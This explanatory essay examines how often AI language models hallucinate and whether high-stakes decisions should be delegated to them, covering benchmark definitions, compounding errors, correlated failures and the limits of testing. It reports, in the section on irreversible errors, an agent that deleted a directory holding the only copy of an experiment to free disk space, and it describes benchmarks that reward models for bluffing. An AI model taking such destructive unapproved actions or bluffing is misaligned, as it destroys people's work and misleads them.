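# Should high-stakes decisions be delegated to AI systems that rarely hallucinate?

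## What is a hallucination, and how often do AI systems produce one?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it, and people now use them for work in which mistakes can have serious consequences, such as legal research, medical notes and financial analysis. The systems have become much more accurate over the past few years, but they still sometimes state false things as fluently and confidently as true ones. These false statements are usually called hallucinations. Whether to delegate an important decision to such a system depends partly on how often it hallucinates, which published rates show less clearly than they seem to.

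### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. Suppose a tenant fell on a broken stair, and her lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent that makes landlords liable once they have written notice of a defect. The chatbot may cite a case that does not exist. It may cite a real case but invent a quotation from the judge. Or it may quote a real case correctly but misstate what the case establishes, for example by applying a rule about commercial leases to a residential one.

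Any of these errors can ruin the argument, but some take much more work to catch than others. Searching a legal database exposes the invented case in a minute. Catching the invented quotation requires opening the judgment and looking for the words. Catching the misused case requires reading and understanding the judgment, which is most of the work the lawyer hoped to save.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, count a claim as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist as described, or if it exists but does not support the claim. A true statement with the wrong source can therefore count as a hallucination. A judge would agree, because the argument in a legal brief depends on its citations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations more simply, as plausible falsehoods. The two groups also disagree about faulty reasoning.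 Kalai and colleagues include miscounting how often a letter appears in a word, while Fan and colleagues treat arithmetic errors as a different kind of failure. That distinction makes no difference to someone who loses money over a wrong figure.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI system's output take effect without a person deciding the matter from scratch. It comes in degrees. At the lowest, the system drafts a brief and the lawyer decides what stays in. At the next, it recommends a precedent for the appeal, and the lawyer accepts or refuses. The system decides when its answer settles the matter, as when a legal aid office lets software choose which tenants get a lawyer. It acts when it also carries out the decision, for instance by filing the brief with the court.

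A reviewer who approves every AI recommendation without reading it has delegated the decision to the system, whatever the office's official policy is. If an AI system invents a precedent while drafting a brief, a lawyer can still catch it before filing, but if the system files its own briefs, the same invented precedent reaches the judge without a lawyer's review.

### Why the rate stays above zero

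Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge body of text. The authors compare writing valid statements with an easier job, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and use the model to sort them: a statement passes if the model assigns it more than a threshold probability. A model that sorts badly, they prove, must also write badly:

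error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. A calibrated system's confidence matches its accuracy, so 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Both subtracted terms tend to be small. The ratio is small for a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining pushes δ down because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities.

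Models hallucinate because they fail to sort true statements from false ones, and some facts follow no pattern that would help them do so. Spelling has patterns a model can learn, but an obscure person's birthday could be any day of the year, and a model that never saw the date in training can't tell it from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for such facts. After pretraining, a model should hallucinate on at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should give false answers to at least a fifth of birthday questions. This minimum holds even if the training text contains no errors. It builds on an idea from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. Docket numbers and the holdings of minor cases seem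 much more like birthdays than like spelling.

Post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, ought to fix hallucinations by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, for its failure to do so. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore earns more on average (0.1 points) than admitting ignorance, so developers who tune models to do well on such tests are training them to bluff. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

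Their remedy is to print a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a target of 0.5 a wrong answer costs one point, and with a target of 0.9 it costs nine. A model that is 80% sure gains by answering under the lenient rule (0.6 points on average) and loses under the strict one (minus 1.0).

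Kalai and colleagues also reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They argue that this is true only of base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. A system that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. This seems right to me in principle, but hardly anyone would want that system, so the practical question of how often a useful model must decline to answer in order to be rarely wrong remains open. Web search does not solve the problem either, because when a search finds nothing, a test that rewards guessing still rewards it.

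### A rate of what?

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes a ranking of their hallucination rates. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test behind the ranking, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. The questions are hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. Models get no web search and are told to answer only if confident. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct, which includes wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals.

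A model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate on this definition gets 60 out of 100 questions right and answers four of the other 40 wrongly. Its error rate depends on the denominator. Those four wrong answers are 10% of the 40 questions it didn't get right, 4% of all 100 responses and, if it declined the other 36 questions, about 6% of the 64 it answered.

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The benchmark also gives a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. The table shows how each model's responses divide per 100 questions, calculated from these published figures. One row adds up to 101 because of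 rounding.

| Model and question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Published or implied hallucination rate | Wrong share of right-or-wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025 set) | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high (2025 set) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max (v1.1) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high (v1.1) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

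Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate looks three times better than GPT-5's, but when either model gave an answer, it was wrong more often than right. Haiku's rate was low because it often declined to answer. That is useful, since 22 false answers do less damage than 49, but a user who got an answer from Haiku had no more reason to trust it than one from GPT-5. The 2026 rows show real progress. Carbon is wrong about five times in a hundred on a question set that is harder for most models than the old one, though it also leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer.

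Argon's net score is below 46, the third-highest score. Because it gave so few wrong answers, this implies that it got fewer than half the questions right, so its 4% rate amounts to between two and four false answers per hundred questions. A low rate does not require much knowledge. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score zero, and Artificial Analysis at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate of all, at 1%.

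Journalists sometimes confuse these measures. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, apparently because it has the highest net score, although Argon has the lower hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, and reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. By that definition, the model's right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of its total.

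The net score is also limited because it subtracts only one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a 50% confidence target in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. A 90% target would subtract nine points, lowering Carbon's score from 54 to about 17 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46 to about minus 130. This is a little unfair to both models, which might have declined more often if they had been told about the larger penalty. But it widens the gap between them from eight points to nearly 150.

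### Claims with sources, package names and supplied data

Short questions with a single right answer are a small part of professional work. The HalluHard benchmark, by Fan and colleagues, is closer to the rest of that work. It has 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and coding. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the tested model is instructed to cite a source for every factual claim. In the three non-coding fields, an automated judge then picks out individual claims, fetches the cited sources in full and checks whether they support those claims.

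Web search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, the best result in the test, and that of GPT-5.2-thinking from 53.8% to 38.2%. On legal questions, Opus with search still failed on 33.0% of claims, and search did not help GPT-5.2-thinking, which failed on 35.6% with it and 33.5% without it.

On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims for which Opus cited a false reference from 38.6% to 7.0%. But with search, 29.5% of its claims lacked support in the source it cited. For the tenant's lawyer, search would remove most of the invented cases but leave many misused ones, which take the longest to catch.

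There are several reasons not to read 30% as a general error rate. Fan and colleagues deliberately chose niche subjects, and some unsupported claims may be true. The models could not open PDF files from the links they found, which is a fixable problem with their tools. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators only 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, though the two annotators agreed with each other just 92.5% of the time. The leading systems date from late 2025. Newer models within a family generally did better on this test, so the 2026 models may well have improved on these figures.

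Hallucinations are easier to measure cleanly in software, because a package (a ready-made bundle of code that programmers download by name) either exists in the public registry or doesn't. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. Across the models, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were for packages that did not exist, or 2.2% to 3.4% when counted by reply. GPT-5.4-mini was the worst of the five per mention but the best per reply, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for nearly a third of the prompts.

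The 2024 study that Churilov repeated found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones, so the open model in the new group has caught up while the commercial models have barely changed. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, but a stricter check ruled out roughly a fifth of those apparent hallucinations, many of them because correct code had used a real package's module name. The remaining hallucinations are still dangerous because all five models invented the same 104 names, and an attacker who manages to register one of them can plant malicious code there. A programmer reading a draft might notice the odd name, but a coding agent that installs packages itself may download it.

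Models seem to hallucinate least when they analyse data they are given. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) let models explore databases of hospital records, wearable-sensor readings and company accounts, then sampled 1,850 of their findings. Hallucination rates ranged from 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 5.7% for Qwen3-Next. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which performed best in the test, had a rate of 4.1%.

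The low rate is good evidence that models mostly stick to the data they are given, but weak evidence that they read it correctly. Liu and colleagues were looking for memorised knowledge, so they counted findings that were factually correct but could not be derived from the data supplied. In one pattern, a query cut off a patient's medication list, and the model filled in drugs that usually go with the diagnosis. They covered misreadings of the data, such as taking a falling trend for a rising one, in a separate analysis of failures.

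### Where "low but nonzero" is accurate

Some AI systems rarely hallucinate about well-documented facts. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, a test of long answers about widely covered topics, even without web search. GPT-5-thinking with search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. About 3% of those questions are themselves faulty, so there is hardly any room left to improve. Answering correctly every time is harder. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test from December 2026 of how often models get easy questions right every time. The top model scored 92.4%. Very small error rates can produce scores like that. If errors were independent, a system that was right 99.9% of the time would get through a hundred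 repeats without a mistake only about 90% of the time.

On expert questions without search, the most cautious models of late 2026 have a hallucination rate that is "low but nonzero", though this depends on their leaving many questions unanswered. The phrase doesn't fit Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the list, which gives a false answer to about one question in five. It does fit package names, where a few per cent of mentions are hallucinated. It was wrong for the best systems of late 2025 when they made detailed, sourced claims about niche points of law, medicine or research, which is the kind of claim a lawyer needs when looking for a precedent on broken stairs.

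## How much harm can a small error rate do?

Suppose an AI system makes a serious error only once in 10,000 uses. Whether that is good enough depends largely on factors outside the system, such as how much harm an error does, how many chances there are to make one, and how many other people rely on the same model. The formulas for estimating the harm are simple, but each rests on assumptions that often fail, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

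### Expected loss

The expected loss from one use is the probability of an error multiplied by its cost. Say a company uses the system to review acquisition contracts, where a false statement about one clause could cost it $50 million. At one error in 10,000 contracts, the expected loss is $5,000 per contract. If the system saves three hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour, the company saves only $1,200 per contract. It would break even at an error rate of about 1 in 42,000.

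The company may not notice this for years. If it reviews 1,000 contracts a year, it has a 90% chance of getting through the first year without a loss, and it can report savings of $1.2 million.

Multiplying probability by cost counts a $50 million loss as exactly 10,000 times as bad as a $5,000 one. That is reasonable for a large insurer, but a company with $20 million in assets would go bankrupt after one $50 million error and never collect the later savings. The calculation is also misleading when the person who makes it doesn't bear the loss, as in the broken-stair case, where the law firm saves hours of work but the tenant loses her claim if there is an error.

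The error rate is usually uncertain too, which can add substantially to the expected loss. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $27,500 per contract, of which $25,000 comes from the higher rate. Since lawyers also misread clauses, the relevant figure is how much more the company would expect to lose with the system than without it.

### Many claims and many steps

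If a document contains n claims, and each has an independent probability p of being false, the chance of at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of an AI system's citations are false, a brief with 60 citations has a 5.8% chance of containing at least one false citation. A firm that files 200 such briefs a year should expect about 12 of them to contain one.

Research papers show the same effect at much lower error rates. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describes an audit that found 4,046 fabricated citations among about 125.6 million references in biomedical papers. That is one reference in 31,000, but it affected about one paper in 890, and by early 2026 the share of papers affected had reached one in 277.

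Real errors are not independent, though. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, audited the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 false citations in those 53 papers, with 13 in the worst. If the 100 had been spread at random across the accepted papers, they would have appeared in about 99 of them. When errors cluster like this, the formula overstates how many documents contain an error and understates how bad the affected ones are.

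Accumulated errors do more harm when an AI agent carries out a long task by itself and every step has to be right. The chance of success is then pⁿ, where p is now the chance of getting a step right and n is the number of steps. If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the chance falls below half at 69 steps.

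Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around. The number of steps a system can complete with success rate s is about

ln(s) / ln(p)

Raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% per step makes the length of task that succeeds half the time about ten times as long, from 69 steps to 693. The same improvement would hardly show on a short test.

Both versions assume that every step is equally reliable, that one error doesn't affect the next, and that nobody corrects anything. Sinha and colleagues tested the second assumption by having models keep a running sum and planting wrong answers in earlier turns. The models then made more mistakes, except for "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a milder effect within single answers from small models, where a claim was 1.08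 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one.

The gap is much larger in agents' work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used step-by-step labels to compare what agents did after right and wrong steps. In software engineering, agents got the next step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In general computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap probably comes from hard tasks, which produce more errors throughout, rather than from one error causing another. Either way, as with the clustered citations, the mistakes are concentrated in fewer runs. At the software engineering rates, about 43% of 28-step runs (the average length) would contain no mistakes, compared with about 26% if the same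 number of mistakes fell at random.

It isn't obvious whether pⁿ overestimates or underestimates success on long tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that success falls faster than the formula predicts. One model, Qwen3 30B, solved 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. The formula predicts 33.0% for the longer tasks. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula applied to that average predicts about 34%.

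Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure stays constant as a task goes on. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that it does, which would mean that an agent that finishes half of one-hour tasks finishes a quarter of two-hour tasks. He has since concluded that the risk declines. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the usual data can't settle this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as tasks that get safer as the agent proceeds. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five frontier models, they point towards a rising risk in one release of the data, but the result in a newer release depends on how the human completion times were obtained. A success rate on one-hour tasks is therefore a poor guide to hundred-hour ones.

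Correcting errors changes the result more than anything discussed above. In an illustrative model by Wang and colleagues, an agent has a 3% chance per step of going wrong, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. If the agent never recovers, it has about a 10% chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps. A 25% chance per step of recovering raises that to about 60%.

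*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme case, in which models made more than a million moves in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake by voting on every move. By the formula, this would be practically impossible at 99% accuracy per step. Voting worked because the puzzle breaks into tiny steps, each with a definite right answer that the models usually found. A legal argument is harder to divide into steps like these.

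### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose an investigator searches a million records for something that appears in ten of them, using a system that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Even if it finds all ten, it also raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms are true. In general, the share of alarms that are true is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of records that contain the thing, s is the share of those that the system flags, and f is the share of the rest that it flags by mistake.

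In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Adam Kucharski considers a model that scans each day's news for an event with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring that day. If the model misses the event 1% of the time when it occurs and reports it 1% of the time when it doesn't, ten of every eleven alerts are false. He takes the 1% from a test of how often models make things up when they summarise short documents. Using that figure probably overstates the problem, because a model that invents a detail in a summary will seldom invent the particular event someone is looking for. His arithmetic is right, but it needs a false-alarm rate measured on the actual search.

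*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting rare violence, gives the accuracy a system needs for half of its flags to be correct. If 1% of cases are real, the system must be at least 99 times as likely to flag a real case as a false one. If only ten in a million are real, it must be about 100,000 times as likely.

Tools that look for hallucinated citations have this problem too. Kim and colleagues measured how often models flagged false citations and how often they flagged genuine ones. The table applies their rates to 10,000 citations, of which 200 (2%) are false.

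| Checker | False citations caught | Genuine citations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 167 | 4,028 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 181 | 1,509 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Database tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 198 | 363 | 35% |

The last row is an upper bound on performance, because Kim and colleagues developed the database tool alongside the test. Even in that row, about two in three flags are wrong.

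The formula also applies the same false-alarm rate to every genuine record. In content moderation, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reports that wrongly flagged posts are usually borderline. Wrongly flagging a borderline post does less harm than wrongly flagging a random one, but borderline posts also take reviewers longer to judge.

A search can still be very useful when 99% of its flags are false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to check a record, checking the 1,010 flagged records takes 84 hours, while checking the full million would take more than 83,000. The danger comes from acting on the flags automatically. If each flag freezes a bank account, the system locks about 1,000 innocent people out of their money while catching ten guilty ones.

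### When everyone has the same fault

Imagine 1,000 hospitals that each use an AI system for one decision, with a 0.1% chance of error. The expected total is one error, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If the same fault causes every error, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 decisions are wrong and a 99.9% chance that none are.

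Partial correlation matters too. If any two hospitals' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 hospitals, a correlation of only 0.1 makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be under independence. Expected loss doesn't reflect this difference, which matters because harm usually grows faster than the number of failures. One hospital with a faulty system can send patients elsewhere, but if all 1,000 systems fail on the same day, there is nowhere to send them.

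*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with the point that institutions using the same model have perfectly correlated errors. Perfect correlation is an extreme case, since two hospitals would give the model different patients' data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their broader 2021 result that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice for each institution and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Buying models from different companies may not make the errors independent either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

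There is less direct evidence of large losses. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that errors in simulated financial markets with adversarial information were five to seven times as large when language models took part as with random traders alone, because the models failed together. Real markets have circuit breakers and people who can intervene.

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the case against shared algorithms. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere. They also warn against a quick analogy with crops, where planting a single species risks total failure. They could add that once one hospital finds a shared fault, a single update can fix it for all 1,000. This helps only if someone finds the fault before it does much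 damage.

### A few errors can do most of the damage

An average error rate counts a misspelt name and a missed court deadline as one error each. Suppose two systems each make ten errors in 10,000 letters. One makes ten spelling mistakes that cost $100 each to fix, or $1,000 in total. The other makes nine such mistakes and gets one filing deadline wrong, which loses a $1 million claim. Their error rates are identical, but the second does about 1,000 times as much damage.

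In *ERRORQUAKE*, Jason Wang (2026) tried to measure how severe models' errors are by scoring each error from 0 to 4, then fitting the formula seismologists use for earthquake sizes. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both gave wrong or imprecise answers to 58.6% of his questions. But in the upper part of the scale, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek, and 13 times rarer for Ministral. The study has a single independent author, covers only open-weight models and failed several preregistered checks, including one for whether a coarser severity scale would give the same ranking. It is reasonable evidence that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are, but not a good basis for choosing between these two models.

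A hallucination rate can also miss the most harmful errors. In *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of AI advice on medical consultations, models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Most of these were omissions. A response can contain no false statements and still leave out a test that the patient needs. But doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases, so even the worst model's advice was safer than no advice.

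Whether an error can be undone often matters more than how wrong it is. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in 2,518 agent runs, and 75% of those actions were irreversible. In one run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the contents of the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished its task, so the benchmark recorded a success. A backup would not have changed the error rate, but it would have reduced the loss of weeks of work to a short delay.

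### Where a high error rate is fine

Some uses can tolerate a system that is usually wrong. Suppose a laboratory can test an AI-generated idea for $10,000, and an idea that works is worth $5 million. If 90% of the ideas are useless, the laboratory still gains an average of $490,000 per test. It would break even if one idea in 500 worked. Comparing the cost of a test with the chance of success times its value is more useful here than looking at the error rate.

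Using a test to filter out bad ideas depends on the test being cheap, reliable and safe. Suppose a test passes 80% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. If one idea in ten is good, 64% of the ideas that pass are good. If only one in a hundred is good, that drops to 14%, because more bad ideas than good ones pass. More tests can fix this, but they cost money.

Much scientific work has no quick, easy test. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that AI has made papers easy to generate, while checking them still takes a lot of work that each new reader has to repeat. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the same gap across the economy, between what AI agents can do and what people have the resources to verify. The laboratory's calculation works for a compound that can be put in a test tube, but much less well for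 a theory that takes an expert a month to assess.

### Cost of error and cost of validation

John D. Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, proposes sorting tasks by how serious an error would be and how hard the output is to check. The table adds other examples to two of his, images and safety-critical code.

| | Errors cost little | Errors cost a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to check | A generated image; a research idea with a quick test | Whether a cited case exists |
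| Expensive to check | A summary of a long report, read out of curiosity | Whether a real case supports the argument; safety-critical code generated by a non-programmer |

Cook's advice for the bottom right-hand corner is to make errors less harmful or output easier to check. Expected loss puts a price on the second option. A check is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the error rate, L is the loss from an error, c is the cost of the check and d is the detection rate, the share of errors it catches. For the acquisition contracts, a review that catches 80% of errors is worth up to $4,000 per contract. That would pay for ten hours of the lawyer's time, over three times what the AI system saved.

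The two axes separate tasks that look alike. The tenant's lawyer can ask the chatbot to give a page number for every quotation, which makes an invented quotation quick to find, but a page number doesn't show whether a case has been misused. The axes leave out how often errors occur, how many outputs someone has to check and whether other users get the same errors.

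## Can testing show that errors are rare enough?

The company with the acquisition contracts breaks even only if its AI system makes a serious mistake in no more than about one contract in 42,000. It could try to measure the rate by running the system on contracts its lawyers have already read and counting the mistakes. This works well for error rates of a few per cent, but measuring very low rates takes more contracts than the company will ever see.

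### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and one trial doesn't affect the next. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the usual upper bound on p is the rate at which a run that good would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

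p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, a thousand trials without a failure still leave room for a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. To run that many, the company would need about 125,000 contracts, or 125 years of work at 1,000 contracts a year. If a lawyer took three hours to check the answers for each contract, at $400 an hour, the checking would cost $150 million.

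Good systems can also easily fail this test. A system that averages one failure per 100,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2.8 million, far lower than the rate the test is meant to establish. The tester can allow one failure, but then the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7 and the test needs 474,000 trials.

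### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aircraft system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

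Fixing faults and extrapolating from the improvement does little to show that errors are rare enough. One tested program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% between the first bug fix and the sixth. Even if that trend had continued, finding the last bug that kept the program from meeting the target would have taken about 340,000 years.

Self-driving cars have the same difficulty. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a manufacturer needs 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars are at least as safe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND research institute, estimated that showing that the cars reliably avoid deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Fleets at the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive that far.

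Crashes are more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes much less driving. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, quotes the engineer Peter Bishop, who concludes from the RAND figures that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in a year. Thomas adds that the cars would have to meet the same conditions as human drivers, and equally often. Crash rates are also weak evidence about deaths unless the cars' crashes are as severe as those of human drivers.

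In the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its accident-free miles. Anyone building such a car would take precautions that justify some confidence in it before it is driven, so it makes more sense to calculate how much the driving adds to that confidence. The objection is fair, but the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

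Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why. They start with an observer who has no prior knowledge of a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a program has run for some time without failing, the odds are 50:50 that it will run for that long again without failing. An observer who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must in effect already believe in those odds before the test begins.

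Butler and Finelli did find one favourable case. If a system receives only one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testing to one in a billion would take just over a year. Contract review is a bit like this, since a company can run thousands of old contracts through a model overnight. But someone has to establish whether each answer is right, as Butler and Finelli also point out. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible for some systems, and that more of the doubt now concerns whether the tester can trust the method of marking.

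### Wrong answer keys

If the answer key to a test of 10,000 legal questions is wrong on 100 of them, a system that answers every question correctly will score 99%, while one that scores 100% has matched all 100 mistakes and has a true error rate of 1%. No score on this test can therefore show that a system's error rate is as low as 0.1%.

Experts can re-examine the questions on which the system and the answer key disagree. This corrects the score of a system that was marked wrong because the key was wrong, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that a system shares with the key, because those answers match. Finding shared mistakes requires checking the key itself, at least on a sample. They seem most likely when a model wrote the key, or when the people who wrote it relied on the same faulty sources that the system learned from.

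Answer keys can be much worse than this. τ-bench is a widely used test in which an AI agent plays a customer service representative, changing bookings and issuing refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that another group found errors in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks in 2025, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. All the agents Rabanser and colleagues tested were significantly more accurate on the 26 sound tasks than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

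### Tests and real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the work the system will do. Suppose 2% of a law firm's real questions concern a kind of lease that never appears in the test, and the system gets 5% of those wrong. Those mistakes alone produce an error rate of 1 in 1,000. The system could answer 300,000 test questions without a mistake and still have an error rate in use that is a hundred times the rule's upper limit of 1 in 100,000.

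Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. This problem is worse for language models because users can ask them anything. A flight-control program has a specified set of inputs, but Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not specify.

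A model may also answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, or change its answer when a user rewords the question. An error-free result therefore applies only to the wordings and runs tested, and a tester who asks each question once learns little about either kind of variation.

### Reliability as distinct from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure this variation directly. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics.

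| Dimension | How they measured it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times and compare the results, the actions taken and the resources used | Little improvement in whether results agree |
| Robustness | Add tool faults, change data formats or reword instructions, then compare accuracy with normal runs | Most models cope with faults and new formats; modest gains on rewording |
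| Predictability | Have agents rate their confidence after each task, then compare the ratings with the results | Better calibration; mixed progress at telling successes from failures |
| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules and grade the harm | Clearly fewer violations |

Outcome consistency shows how these metrics differ from accuracy. If an agent succeeds on a share q of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

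(2q − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time on every task has the same accuracy but scores 0.04. The first agent is much easier to use safely because users can learn which tasks not to give it.

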